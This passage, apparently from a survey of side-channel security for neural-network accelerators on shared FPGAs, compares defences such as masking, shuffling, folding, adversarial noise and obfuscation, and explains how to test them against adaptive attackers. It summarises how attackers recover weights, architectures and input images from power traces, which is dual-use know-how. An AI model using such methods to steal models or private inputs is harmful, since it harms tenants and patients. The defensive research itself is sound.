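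Yan and colleagues point out that masking does not hide the architecture, since the same layers still run in the same order for the same time. They add that attackers can use machine learning to exploit the joint statistics of the shares, much as a second-order attack does. Masking is therefore weaker than a first-order test suggests, but the attacker still has to extract those statistics from the noise.

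### Changing which multiplications happen together

The order of a layer's multiplications doesn't affect the result, so a designer can choose an order that is hard to attack. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, Zhu, Lin and Zhou (2025) reorganised the first convolutional layer of three image networks on a PYNQ-Z2 board. The original circuit groups multiplications by output channel, while the new one multiplies a single input value by the weights of several channels at once.

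An attacker guessing one 8-bit weight has 256 possibilities to test. If eight channels run together, the measured power also includes seven other unknown products, which act as noise. Guessing all eight weights together would mean testing 256⁸ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) combinations.

| Network | Correct weights, original | Correct weights, parallel channels | Average rank of the right weight, parallel channels |
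|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Above 96% | About 24% | Above 45 |
| VGG-16 and MobileNet | Above 96% | Below 4.5% | 100 to 130 |
| Pure guessing | 0.4% | 0.4% | 128.5 |

LeNet-5 did worst, probably because it has only six channels to combine, while the other two networks used 8 to 32. The method needs no retraining and no random numbers. Zhu and colleagues report that one version of the circuit cuts resource overhead by 84% and another improves timing by 83%, apparently compared with masking. The evidence is thin because it covers only one layer and an attack that ranks one weight at a time. The other products also depend on the same known input, so an attacker with a better model of the circuit might be able to use them as signal instead of noise.

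The reordering could make photographs easier to steal, because a single pixel now drives many multipliers in the same clock cycle. The attack on digits by Moini and colleagues relied on this kind of link between one pixel and one voltage reading. Zhu and colleagues did not test for this risk, and a tenant with private inputs should do so before using the method.

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who wants to learn only the class of the input. They generated accelerators with FINN, ran them on a ZCU104 board and trained a network to use electromagnetic traces to identify which of ten kinds of object a small photograph showed. More folding (sharing of physical units) made the attack less accurate.

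| Folding | Class identified correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the most folded design still leaks, despite running at a thirteenth of the speed. Folding may still be worthwhile for a tenant with spare capacity, because it needs neither retraining nor extra logic. But Liu and colleagues held a probe against the back of the chip, and had to move it for the most folded design because the strongest signal was in a different place. An on-chip sensor might give different results.

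They also compared circuits built from lookup tables with circuits that use DSP blocks and block memories. Using lookup tables for everything lowered the attack's accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 38.1% to 39.6% for the other combinations. Part of that gap could be chance, since there were about 1,000 test images.

An attack trained on one of these four circuits did little better than guessing on the others, even though all four ran the same network. Changing the circuit from time to time would therefore force an attacker to start again. Keeping the circuit secret is less reliable. Etim and colleagues describe an attack that used electromagnetic measurements to work out the data flow and scheduling of a commercial accelerator with an encrypted design.

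### Shuffling and random delays

Shuffling randomizes the order of operations for each inference. If n operations can run in any order, the one the attacker is targeting falls at a given moment in only one run out of n. The correlation with the right guess drops n-fold, so the attacker needs n² times as many traces. But an attacker who adds up the readings from all n moments always includes the right one, and needs only about n times as many traces as without shuffling. For 64 operations, that is about 64 times as many instead of 4,096.

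Shuffling adds very little overhead on a processor that executes one operation at a time. *BlackJack* adds it to a microcontroller, increasing time per inference by 0.56% and area by 2.46%. Brosch, Probst and Sigl also proposed shuffling for neural networks in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022), and *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists it with masking and noise as a defense for language models that run partly on embedded FPGA logic.

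A highly parallel accelerator has less to shuffle. If it performs all 64 multiplications in one clock cycle, there is no order to randomize. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes shuffling as incompatible with parallel processors for this reason. An accelerator with a lot of folding is a better candidate for shuffling because it can choose at random which neuron to compute next.

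The shuffling can also leak information. The standard Fisher–Yates method goes through a list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. If attackers can read those choices from the power trace, they can restore the original order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* presents a version that resists this attack. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that shuffling the multiplications inside a neuron does not stop an attacker from identifying the activation function from its execution time.

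Shuffling the pixels of the lesion company's photograph would give the attacker brightness values without their positions. Those values could still show how much of the photograph is dark, which might hint at the size of the lesion. Shuffling would also require the accelerator to hold the whole photograph before it starts, whereas many designs start as soon as the first rows arrive.

Random delays keep operations in the same order but change when they run. Suppose an accelerator takes in one pixel per clock cycle and waits between 0 and 9 cycles before each of 224 rows. The delays add about 1,000 cycles to the original 50,176, or 2%. By the hundredth row, the total delay varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 29 cycles, so an attacker who can't see the delays would misplace pixels by about that much. The accelerator should process random dummy pixels while it waits, because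 an idle pause would show the attacker where each row begins.

Yan and colleagues consider delays useless against attackers who use convolutional networks, because such a network applies the same small filters along the whole trace and can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. This objection is convincing for attacks that recover the model's architecture, since delays don't change the order of the layers. It is weaker for attacks that recover photographs, where the attacker has to know which pixel each part of the trace corresponds to. Yan and colleagues also cite a defence that randomly varied the clock and raised the number of traces needed to recover an AES key 100-fold, to as many as 800,000, but it was tested against a correlation attack, not a trained network.

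### Swapping the weights between inferences

Masking changes the data in every run, and a tenant can similarly change the weights. Kurian and colleagues train several versions of each layer so that any version works with any version of the next. For every batch of training data, the software picks one version of each layer at random and updates only those. A second training goal keeps the versions' weights different. The accelerator also picks versions at random during inference. Two versions of each of 18 layers give 262,144 possible networks, although an attacker who works on one layer at a time faces only two versions.

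The method was tested on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for neural networks, by comparing average traces for a fixed input with those for random inputs. Scores above 4.5 indicate a leak. In a small digit-recognition network with two versions of each layer, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because the input causes most of the leak there. With eight versions and much stronger pressure on them to differ, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above.

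Accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, partly because the Edge TPU can't run only the selected version of a convolutional layer, so it computes every version and discards the others. An FPGA accelerator could read only the selected version from memory, which should greatly reduce the overhead. The method would suit a tenant that wants to protect its weights and can retrain its own model, but it does not protect input photographs.

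Meyers also introduces training methods that reduce leakage. Another approach skips some operations at random, which makes the result approximate. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks approximation-based countermeasures for neural networks, so such defences look fragile.

### AIAShield: noise designed to mislead an attacker

A small, carefully calculated change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The neural networks that attackers use to read power traces have the same weakness, and the defence AIAShield (Yan et al., 2023) exploits it. Its noise generator uses ring oscillators, as an ordinary fence does, but controls them with a precomputed pattern.

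1. The defender loads the accelerator and a time-to-digital converter onto a board of the same kind, runs many networks and records their traces.
2. It trains a substitute attacker, a network f that reads a trace T and lists the layers that produced it.
3. It calculates the noise that misleads this substitute. To cause as many errors as possible, it uses

   δ = ε · sign(∇ L(f(T), M)),

   where M is the true list of layers, L measures the substitute's error, and the gradient ∇ shows how each voltage reading affects that error. Every reading then moves up or down by the same small amount ε. The defender combines the results from many traces into one pattern.
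4. It translates the pattern into settings for 32 groups of 64 oscillators. Because oscillators change the voltage only crudely, software measures what each setting really does and corrects the pattern until the errors are small.
5. During real inference, the oscillators play the pattern alongside the network.

The defender can also steer the attacker towards a particular wrong answer. To choose that answer, Yan and colleagues took a program that normally searches for good network designs and made it search for the worst. For small colour photographs, it chose a network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, which reached only 40% accuracy. The defender then calculates, in many small steps, noise that makes the power trace look as if it came from that network.

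This second method was tested on NVDLA against the same attack and the same fences described earlier.

| Defence | Layer errors, digits | Layer errors, photographs | Accuracy of stolen network, digits | Accuracy of stolen network, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95% | 37% | 96% | 52% |
| Sensor-controlled fence | 98% | 74% | 97% | 52% |
| AIAShield | 98% | 75% | 94% | 43% |
| Victims' own networks | – | – | 95% | 60% |

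AIAShield is no better than the sensor-controlled fence when judged by layer errors alone, but it makes stolen networks that classify photographs less effective. For digit recognition, even the worst stolen network works well enough that the attacker loses almost nothing.

The noise also has to work against attackers whose networks differ from the substitute. When the attacker used one of four other networks, including a transformer, the stolen photograph networks reached 45% to 50% accuracy, so the noise lost part of its advantage over the fences. Moving the oscillators away from the attacker's sensor made little difference, with accuracy at 42%.

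AIAShield and BoMaNet each added about 8,000 lookup tables, though they protect different secrets. Yan and colleagues compare the increases as percentages, 10% for AIAShield and 430% for BoMaNet, which is misleading because BoMaNet's network was tiny.

AIAShield doesn't require the tenant to change or retrain its model, but the defender must calculate new noise for each model. Even a small timing shift can make the noise ineffective. At 200 MHz, instead of the 10 MHz used in these tests, the oscillators would have to follow the noise pattern much more closely. Because the pattern is the same in every inference, the power traces from two photographs differ as much as they would without the noise, so AIAShield probably does little to protect inputs.

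### Disguising the architecture in software

A tenant can also restructure the network so that its trace comes from a different architecture. For instance, it can split a layer in two or add channels whose weights are zero, without changing the answer. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) chooses among such changes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. It made ResNet-18 differ from the original by 44 layers while adding 2% to its running time. In another test, it made a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93, which also increased running time by 2%.

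A disguised architecture that differs greatly from the original doesn't necessarily hurt the thief. *ObfuNAS* (2022) points out that it may be as accurate as the original, or more so, once the thief has trained it. Yan and colleagues report that networks stolen from behind NeurObfuscator's disguise were in some cases 2.5% more accurate. Noise can have the same effect. One kind that they tested on photographs led the thief to networks with 63% accuracy, compared with 60% for the victims' own.

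ObfuNAS therefore searches for disguises that perform badly when trained. According to Yan and colleagues, it lowers the thief's accuracy by only about 1% to 3% and the victim's by about 1%. Few tenants would accept that tradeoff. A disguise that adds 2% to running time without reducing accuracy is easier to justify, but mainly for a tenant whose unpublished design is valuable for its speed or size, since a thief who wants only accuracy can usually start from a good public network.

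## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Researchers often test a new defence against an attack designed before the defence existed. A real attacker on a shared FPGA could rent a region beside the same defence, record power traces there and train the attack on them. A provider should run this adaptive attack itself before it sells the defence to tenants.

### The order of the tests

Suppose the provider wants to know whether a fence protects the lesion company's diagnoses. The test has six steps:

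1. Fix the secret and the attacker's knowledge. Here the secret is one bit per photograph, malignant or benign. The attacker has a copy of the accelerator and its own lesion photographs, and can record each of the company's photographs once. It also knows exactly how the fence works, apart from the random numbers that the fence draws while running. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle.
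2. Record traces of the same photographs with the fence off and on. The provider should alternate between the two at random, so that a slow change in temperature doesn't look like an effect of the fence.
3. Run a leakage test, which checks whether the readings depend on the data at all.
4. Run the best known attack on both sets of traces.
5. Retrain that attack on traces recorded with the fence on, then test it on photographs that it has not seen.
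6. Measure what the defence costs the victim in accuracy, speed, chip area and power.

Step 4 includes the undefended traces because an attack that fails on those is too weak to test the fence. *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) warns that a failed attack based on poor assumptions gives a false sense of security, since a better one may need far fewer traces. If the defence inserts random delays, for instance, the provider should try to realign the traces before attacking them.

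By the earlier estimate, a strong fence would cut the attacker's accuracy from 80% to about 53%. To reliably distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing, the test also needs about 3,600 photographs, half of them showing malignant cases. The accelerator processes that many in 36 seconds.

### What a leakage test can detect

The usual leakage test comes from cryptography. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed it in 2011 in *A Testing Methodology for Side Channel Resistance Validation*, with the aim of testing a device within six hours. To apply it to inference, the provider runs one fixed photograph many times, mixed in random order with varying photographs. For each moment in the trace, it then calculates

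t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average readings for the fixed and varying photographs, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone produces such a value in about one reading out of 100,000.

In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied the test to a cipher on an Artix-7 FPGA, with 20,000 traces per configuration. The power measurements exceeded the threshold at 84 points and the electromagnetic measurements at 10. These counts show that the circuit leaks, but not how many traces an attacker would need to recover the key.

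A result below the threshold is harder to interpret because t grows with the square root of the number of traces. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.03 sensor steps and individual readings have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 traces in each set, t is about 2.1 and the accelerator passes, but with 100,000 in each set, t is about 6.7 and it fails. Finding no leak in N traces therefore doesn't rule out a leak in 10N. This also applies to the masked accelerators described earlier. BoMaNet showed no first-order leak of its weights in 2 million traces, but 20 million might reveal one.

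The provider can instead decide in advance how small a leak it wants to find. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, give a formula for the number of traces this takes. If the provider accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the leak at a single moment, it is approximately

N = 52 / d²,

where N counts the traces in both sets together and d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. On three devices running AES, the smallest differences that allowed a simple attack to succeed were around d = 0.04, which takes about 32,500 traces to detect. Whitnall and Oswald argue that evaluators should also consider leaks of d = 0.001, because researchers have broken masked hardware with up to 500 million traces. Detecting a leak that small takes nearly 52 million traces.

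A sensible choice for N is the number of traces an attacker could collect while the tenant uses the model. The lesion company processes about 22 million photographs over three years. The provider can record that many traces in two and a half days by running a copy of the accelerator continuously at 100 photographs a second. If a tenant already runs at full speed all day, the copy would produce traces no faster than an attacker could collect them.

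Long traces cause false alarms. A sensor running at 200 MHz takes 2 million readings while the company's accelerator processes one photograph, so about 20 readings would exceed the threshold by chance. *Rosita++* (2021) calls the usual threshold inadequate for traces with many readings. Goodwill and colleagues reduce false alarms by running the test twice and counting a leak only if it appears at the same moment and in the same direction both times. Whitnall and Oswald prefer to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of readings. For a 5% risk over 2 million readings, this raises the threshold to about 5.6.

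The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for these tests, allowed too many false alarms. According to Whitnall and Oswald, a device with no leak had more than a 50% chance of failing once its traces reached 600 readings. A second edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has since replaced it.

The test can also miss a leak that is easy to exploit. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2018) gives the example of a fixed input that produces an 8-bit value with four ones. Random 8-bit values also have four ones on average, so the averages match and the test finds no leak at that point in the trace. Other points in a long trace will usually reveal the leak, and the provider can repeat the test with several fixed photographs.

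Masking creates a more serious problem. Suppose a circuit splits a secret bit into two shares, and the power reading equals the number of shares that are 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the reading is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the reading is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so a test that compares averages finds no difference, yet without noise a single reading reveals the secret. A second-order test, which compares variances, would catch this leak. Standaert found that detection is already difficult with four shares, even where a trivial attack works. Noise makes masking safer, so a provider should test a masked accelerator with as little background noise as possible.

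Whitnall and Oswald add that an attack can need far fewer traces than detection, because the attacker looks for one specific leak with a method designed for it. A leakage test is therefore most useful for quickly rejecting a faulty masked design. A fence leaves the accelerator's power use dependent on the data, so the provider learns more from an actual attack than from a leakage test.

### Measuring how well an attack works

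Different secrets call for different measures of success, and each measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Traces needed | How long an attacker must record | Better attacks, and secrets that appear only once |
| Leakage test | Whether average readings depend on the data | Leaks that leave the average unchanged, and how easily an attacker can use a leak |
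| Architecture error rate | How many layers the attacker gets wrong | Whether the stolen network still works well |
| Classification accuracy | How often the attacker learns an image's class | Which images are most at risk, and details other than the class |
| Image similarity | How closely a recovered picture matches the original | Whether the picture reveals the detail that matters |

The number of traces an attack needs varies by chance, so one successful attack gives only a rough figure. Shuffling the recorded traces and repeating the attack many times gives a better one. In *Power Side-Channel Evaluation using Multi-FPGA Systems* (2026), Tavva, Carlson and colleagues did this with 100,000 traces of a processor and averaged the results of 50 attacks on each of eight key bytes.

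The architecture error rate can make two defences look equally good when they are not, as it did with AIAShield and the sensor-controlled fence.

The provider has to compare the attacker's classification accuracy with what guessing would achieve. If 95% of lesions are benign, an attacker who always answers "benign" is right 95% of the time without recording any power measurements. The provider should therefore report the attacker's accuracy separately for malignant and benign lesions.

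An image similarity score depends on the reference image. One grey reconstruction by Etim and colleagues scored 0.609 against a grey version of the original photograph and 0.512 against the colour original. The provider therefore has to use the same reference with the defence off and on. Even then, a low score doesn't prove that a patient's photograph is safe, because a blurred outline might still show an irregular lesion.

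### A defence that replaces pixel values

Etim and colleagues tested their own defence alongside their attack on colour photographs, and their results show why retraining matters. Before the accelerator processes a photograph, a lookup table replaces each pixel value with another. The attacker's readings follow the number of ones in each binary value, so each replacement has a different number of ones from the original.

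The table has a budget B, the largest permitted change in brightness. For a pixel of brightness i, it considers every value j within the budget that has a different number of ones, and picks the one with the largest

|j − i| / |HW(j) − HW(i)|,

where HW is the number of ones. With a budget of 30, brightness 100 becomes 130. In binary, 100 has three ones and 130 has two. The attacker's view of the pixel changes by one level out of a possible eight, while the victim's network sees a pixel that is 30 levels brighter.

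This rule is a poor choice for the victim because it tends to change brightness a lot and the number of ones only a little. With a budget of 30, it changes brightness by 29.0 levels and the number of ones by only 1.0, averaged over all 256 values.

In a small hardware test, the defence still appeared to work. Seven trained attackers each used real traces to try to classify six high-contrast photographs. They got 16 of 42 answers right without the defence and 6 with it.

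Etim and colleagues got different results from a much larger test in software. They converted 50,000 photographs into the counts of ones that a perfect sensor would read, and measured how often victims and attackers chose the right class out of 1,000. The table shows the results for VGG-19 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The retrained attackers had been trained on photographs that the defence had altered.

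| Budget | VGG-19 victim | VGG-19 attacker | VGG-19 attacker, retrained | Transformer victim | Transformer attacker | Transformer attacker, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4% | 63.6% | – | 79.7% | 59.3% | – |
| 30 | 28.5% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 67.6% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| 60 | 2.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% | 25.2% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| 90 | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |

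At the smallest budget, the VGG-19 victim lost 43.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the attacker lost only 3. The accuracy of ConvNeXt, the most robust victim network, fell from 84.1% to 73.2%, which would still be a large loss for a medical service. At the largest budget, the defence reduced the transformer attacker's accuracy to 45.5%, but retraining the attacker raised it to 56.5%, close to its accuracy without any defence.

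Retraining works because the lookup table is public and never changes. A pixel of brightness 100 becomes 130 in every photograph, and pixels do not move. An attacker can therefore run its own labelled photographs through the same table and learn what the altered versions look like. The attacker loses information only where values that used to have different numbers of binary ones now have the same number. At the largest budget, three passes through the altered training photographs recovered about 11 of the 14 percentage points that the transformer attacker had lost, but less than 2 of the 11 that the VGG-19 attacker had lost.

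Retraining made the VGG-19 attacker slightly worse at budgets of 30 and 60, probably because the training was so short. A real attacker would keep whichever version worked better, so a provider should evaluate the defence against that version.

The software test favours the attacker in one respect, because it leaves out the noise of a real sensor. The defence gives black pixels one 1 instead of none, and white pixels seven instead of eight. This reduces the difference between black and white from eight 1s to six, so an attacker who averages repeated recordings needs about 1.8 times as many to get the same result. This may explain part of the improvement in the hardware test, but six selected photographs are too few to tell. The attackers in that test also hadn't retrained.

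Etim and colleagues report retraining only for the attackers. The victim could also train its own network on altered photographs and would probably recover some of the accuracy lost to the defence, but this wouldn't make the attacker any less accurate.

Etim and colleagues suggest two improvements that they have not tested. One is to look for replacement pixel values that greatly change the number of ones in binary but barely change brightness, such as 127 for 128. At a budget of 30, this rule would change the number of ones by 3.5 on average and brightness by 15.6 levels. It would probably harm the victim less, but an attacker could still retrain if the table stayed fixed.

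The other option is to draw a new, secret pattern of changes for every inference, so that the attacker has no fixed table to learn. The attacker could still train on many random patterns and average neighbouring pixels, so this version needs the same adaptive test. The victim's network would also have to tolerate every pattern.

A third variant adds an artificial shadow to each photograph. With the shadow, three of the seven attackers still chose the right class for one of the two photographs tested, although none did with the larger pixel changes. Etim and colleagues think the shadow's sharp edges may have made the photograph easier to recognise from its power trace.

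### Conditions to vary

A defence may work on one board with one sensor and fail elsewhere. A provider should vary at least these conditions:

- **Sensor type and position.** Attackers choose both, so the provider should judge the defence by the most successful sensor. The DSP sensor described earlier needed more than twice as many traces in its worst position as in its best.
- **Victim clock.** Etim and colleagues suggest a sweep of clock frequencies as a next experiment. The provider should include the slowest clock that tenants may choose, because it gives a sensor the most readings per operation.
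- **Number of other tenants.** The protective noise that Karachalios measured from busy neighbours disappears when they leave, so the provider should include a test in which only the attacker and the victim are active.
- **Repeated inputs.** The provider should let the attacker record each photograph once, ten times and thousands of times. It should also test similar frames from a fixed camera, since Etim and colleagues did not measure how much small differences between frames would reduce the quality of a reconstruction.
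- **Board.** The attacker should train on one board and attack another, as a real one might have to. The provider should also test the model of board that it actually rents out.

Three sensors, eight positions, three clocks, three numbers of neighbours and three boards give 648 combinations. Recording 20,000 traces for each, with the defence off and on, takes about three days at 100 photographs a second. But retraining the attack for every combination would take 54 days if each retraining took two hours on one GPU. The provider can save time by running the existing attack on every combination and retraining it only for those where the defence looks weakest, plus a random sample of the rest.

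These estimates assume that the provider can save traces as fast as the accelerator produces them. Etim and colleagues needed 33 minutes per picture, and at that rate 20,000 pictures would take 458 days for a single combination. They suggest writing the readings to the board's memory and copying them off afterwards.

### Platforms for testing

Laboratories often use boards designed for side-channel measurements. Waszkiewicz used a ChipWhisperer CW305 to hold the FPGA and separate equipment to record its power use. Such a board gives clean traces and helps testers find faults in a masked design. But a cloud attacker would use a sensor inside the chip, on a board with a different power supply, so the provider also needs to test on its own hardware.

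Simulation can find some leaks before a circuit runs on a board. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, simulation is generally less accurate than measurement because it often leaves out voltage drops in the wiring and differences between chips.

Tavva and colleagues combine simulation with measurement in Scissors, a method that spreads a large design over several FPGAs. It first simulates the design to calculate how closely each signal's switching follows the secret. It then puts the parts with the most revealing signals on one FPGA with a voltage sensor and moves the rest to other FPGAs, so the sensor picks up less unrelated activity. In a simulation of a single-core processor running AES, 68 of 43,866 signals were enough to recover the key within 50 traces.

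Tavva and colleagues then measured the single-core processor and a four-core one on Alveo U200 boards. They compared Scissors with TritonPart, which divides a design without regard to leakage.

| Processor | Arrangement | FPGAs | Traces needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core | Whole processor on one FPGA | 1 | 49,000 |
| Single-core | Divided by TritonPart | 2 | 43,000 |
| Single-core | Divided by Scissors | 2 | 12,000 |
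| Four-core | Divided by TritonPart | 2 | 111,000 |
| Four-core | Divided by Scissors | 2 | 66,000 |

The first three tests used the same single-core processor and the same secret, so the fourfold difference comes from how the design was divided and placed. A provider that measured only the whole processor might credit a defence with protection that came from unrelated activity. Tavva and colleagues therefore recommend testing under conditions that favour the attacker.

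A provider could adapt this method to inference by putting the first layers of a network on the measured FPGA and the later layers on another. Comparing the result with a test of the whole network on one chip would show how much the later layers mask leakage from the first. Tavva and colleagues tested processors and ciphers but no neural networks. The link between FPGAs also forces the design to run slowly. Their four-core processor ran at 100 kHz and the sensor at 100 MHz, giving 1,000 readings per clock cycle. An attack on a divided accelerator would therefore give a conservative lower limit on the number of traces an attacker needs, and the provider would still have to test at full speed.

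### Defences that other groups have tested

When a second group tests a defence, it may use a stronger attack or a less favourable board than the inventors did. Active fences have had the most testing by other groups. Glamočanin and colleagues measured less protection from a random fence than Krautter and colleagues had, and Yan and colleagues found that attackers could still obtain useful networks despite a sensor-controlled fence.

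Disguised architectures and approximate computation did worse when other groups tested them. No other group appears to have published a retest of SHIELD, AIAShield or ModuloNET in 2025 or 2026. Etim and colleagues list comparing their pixel changes with AIAShield as future work.
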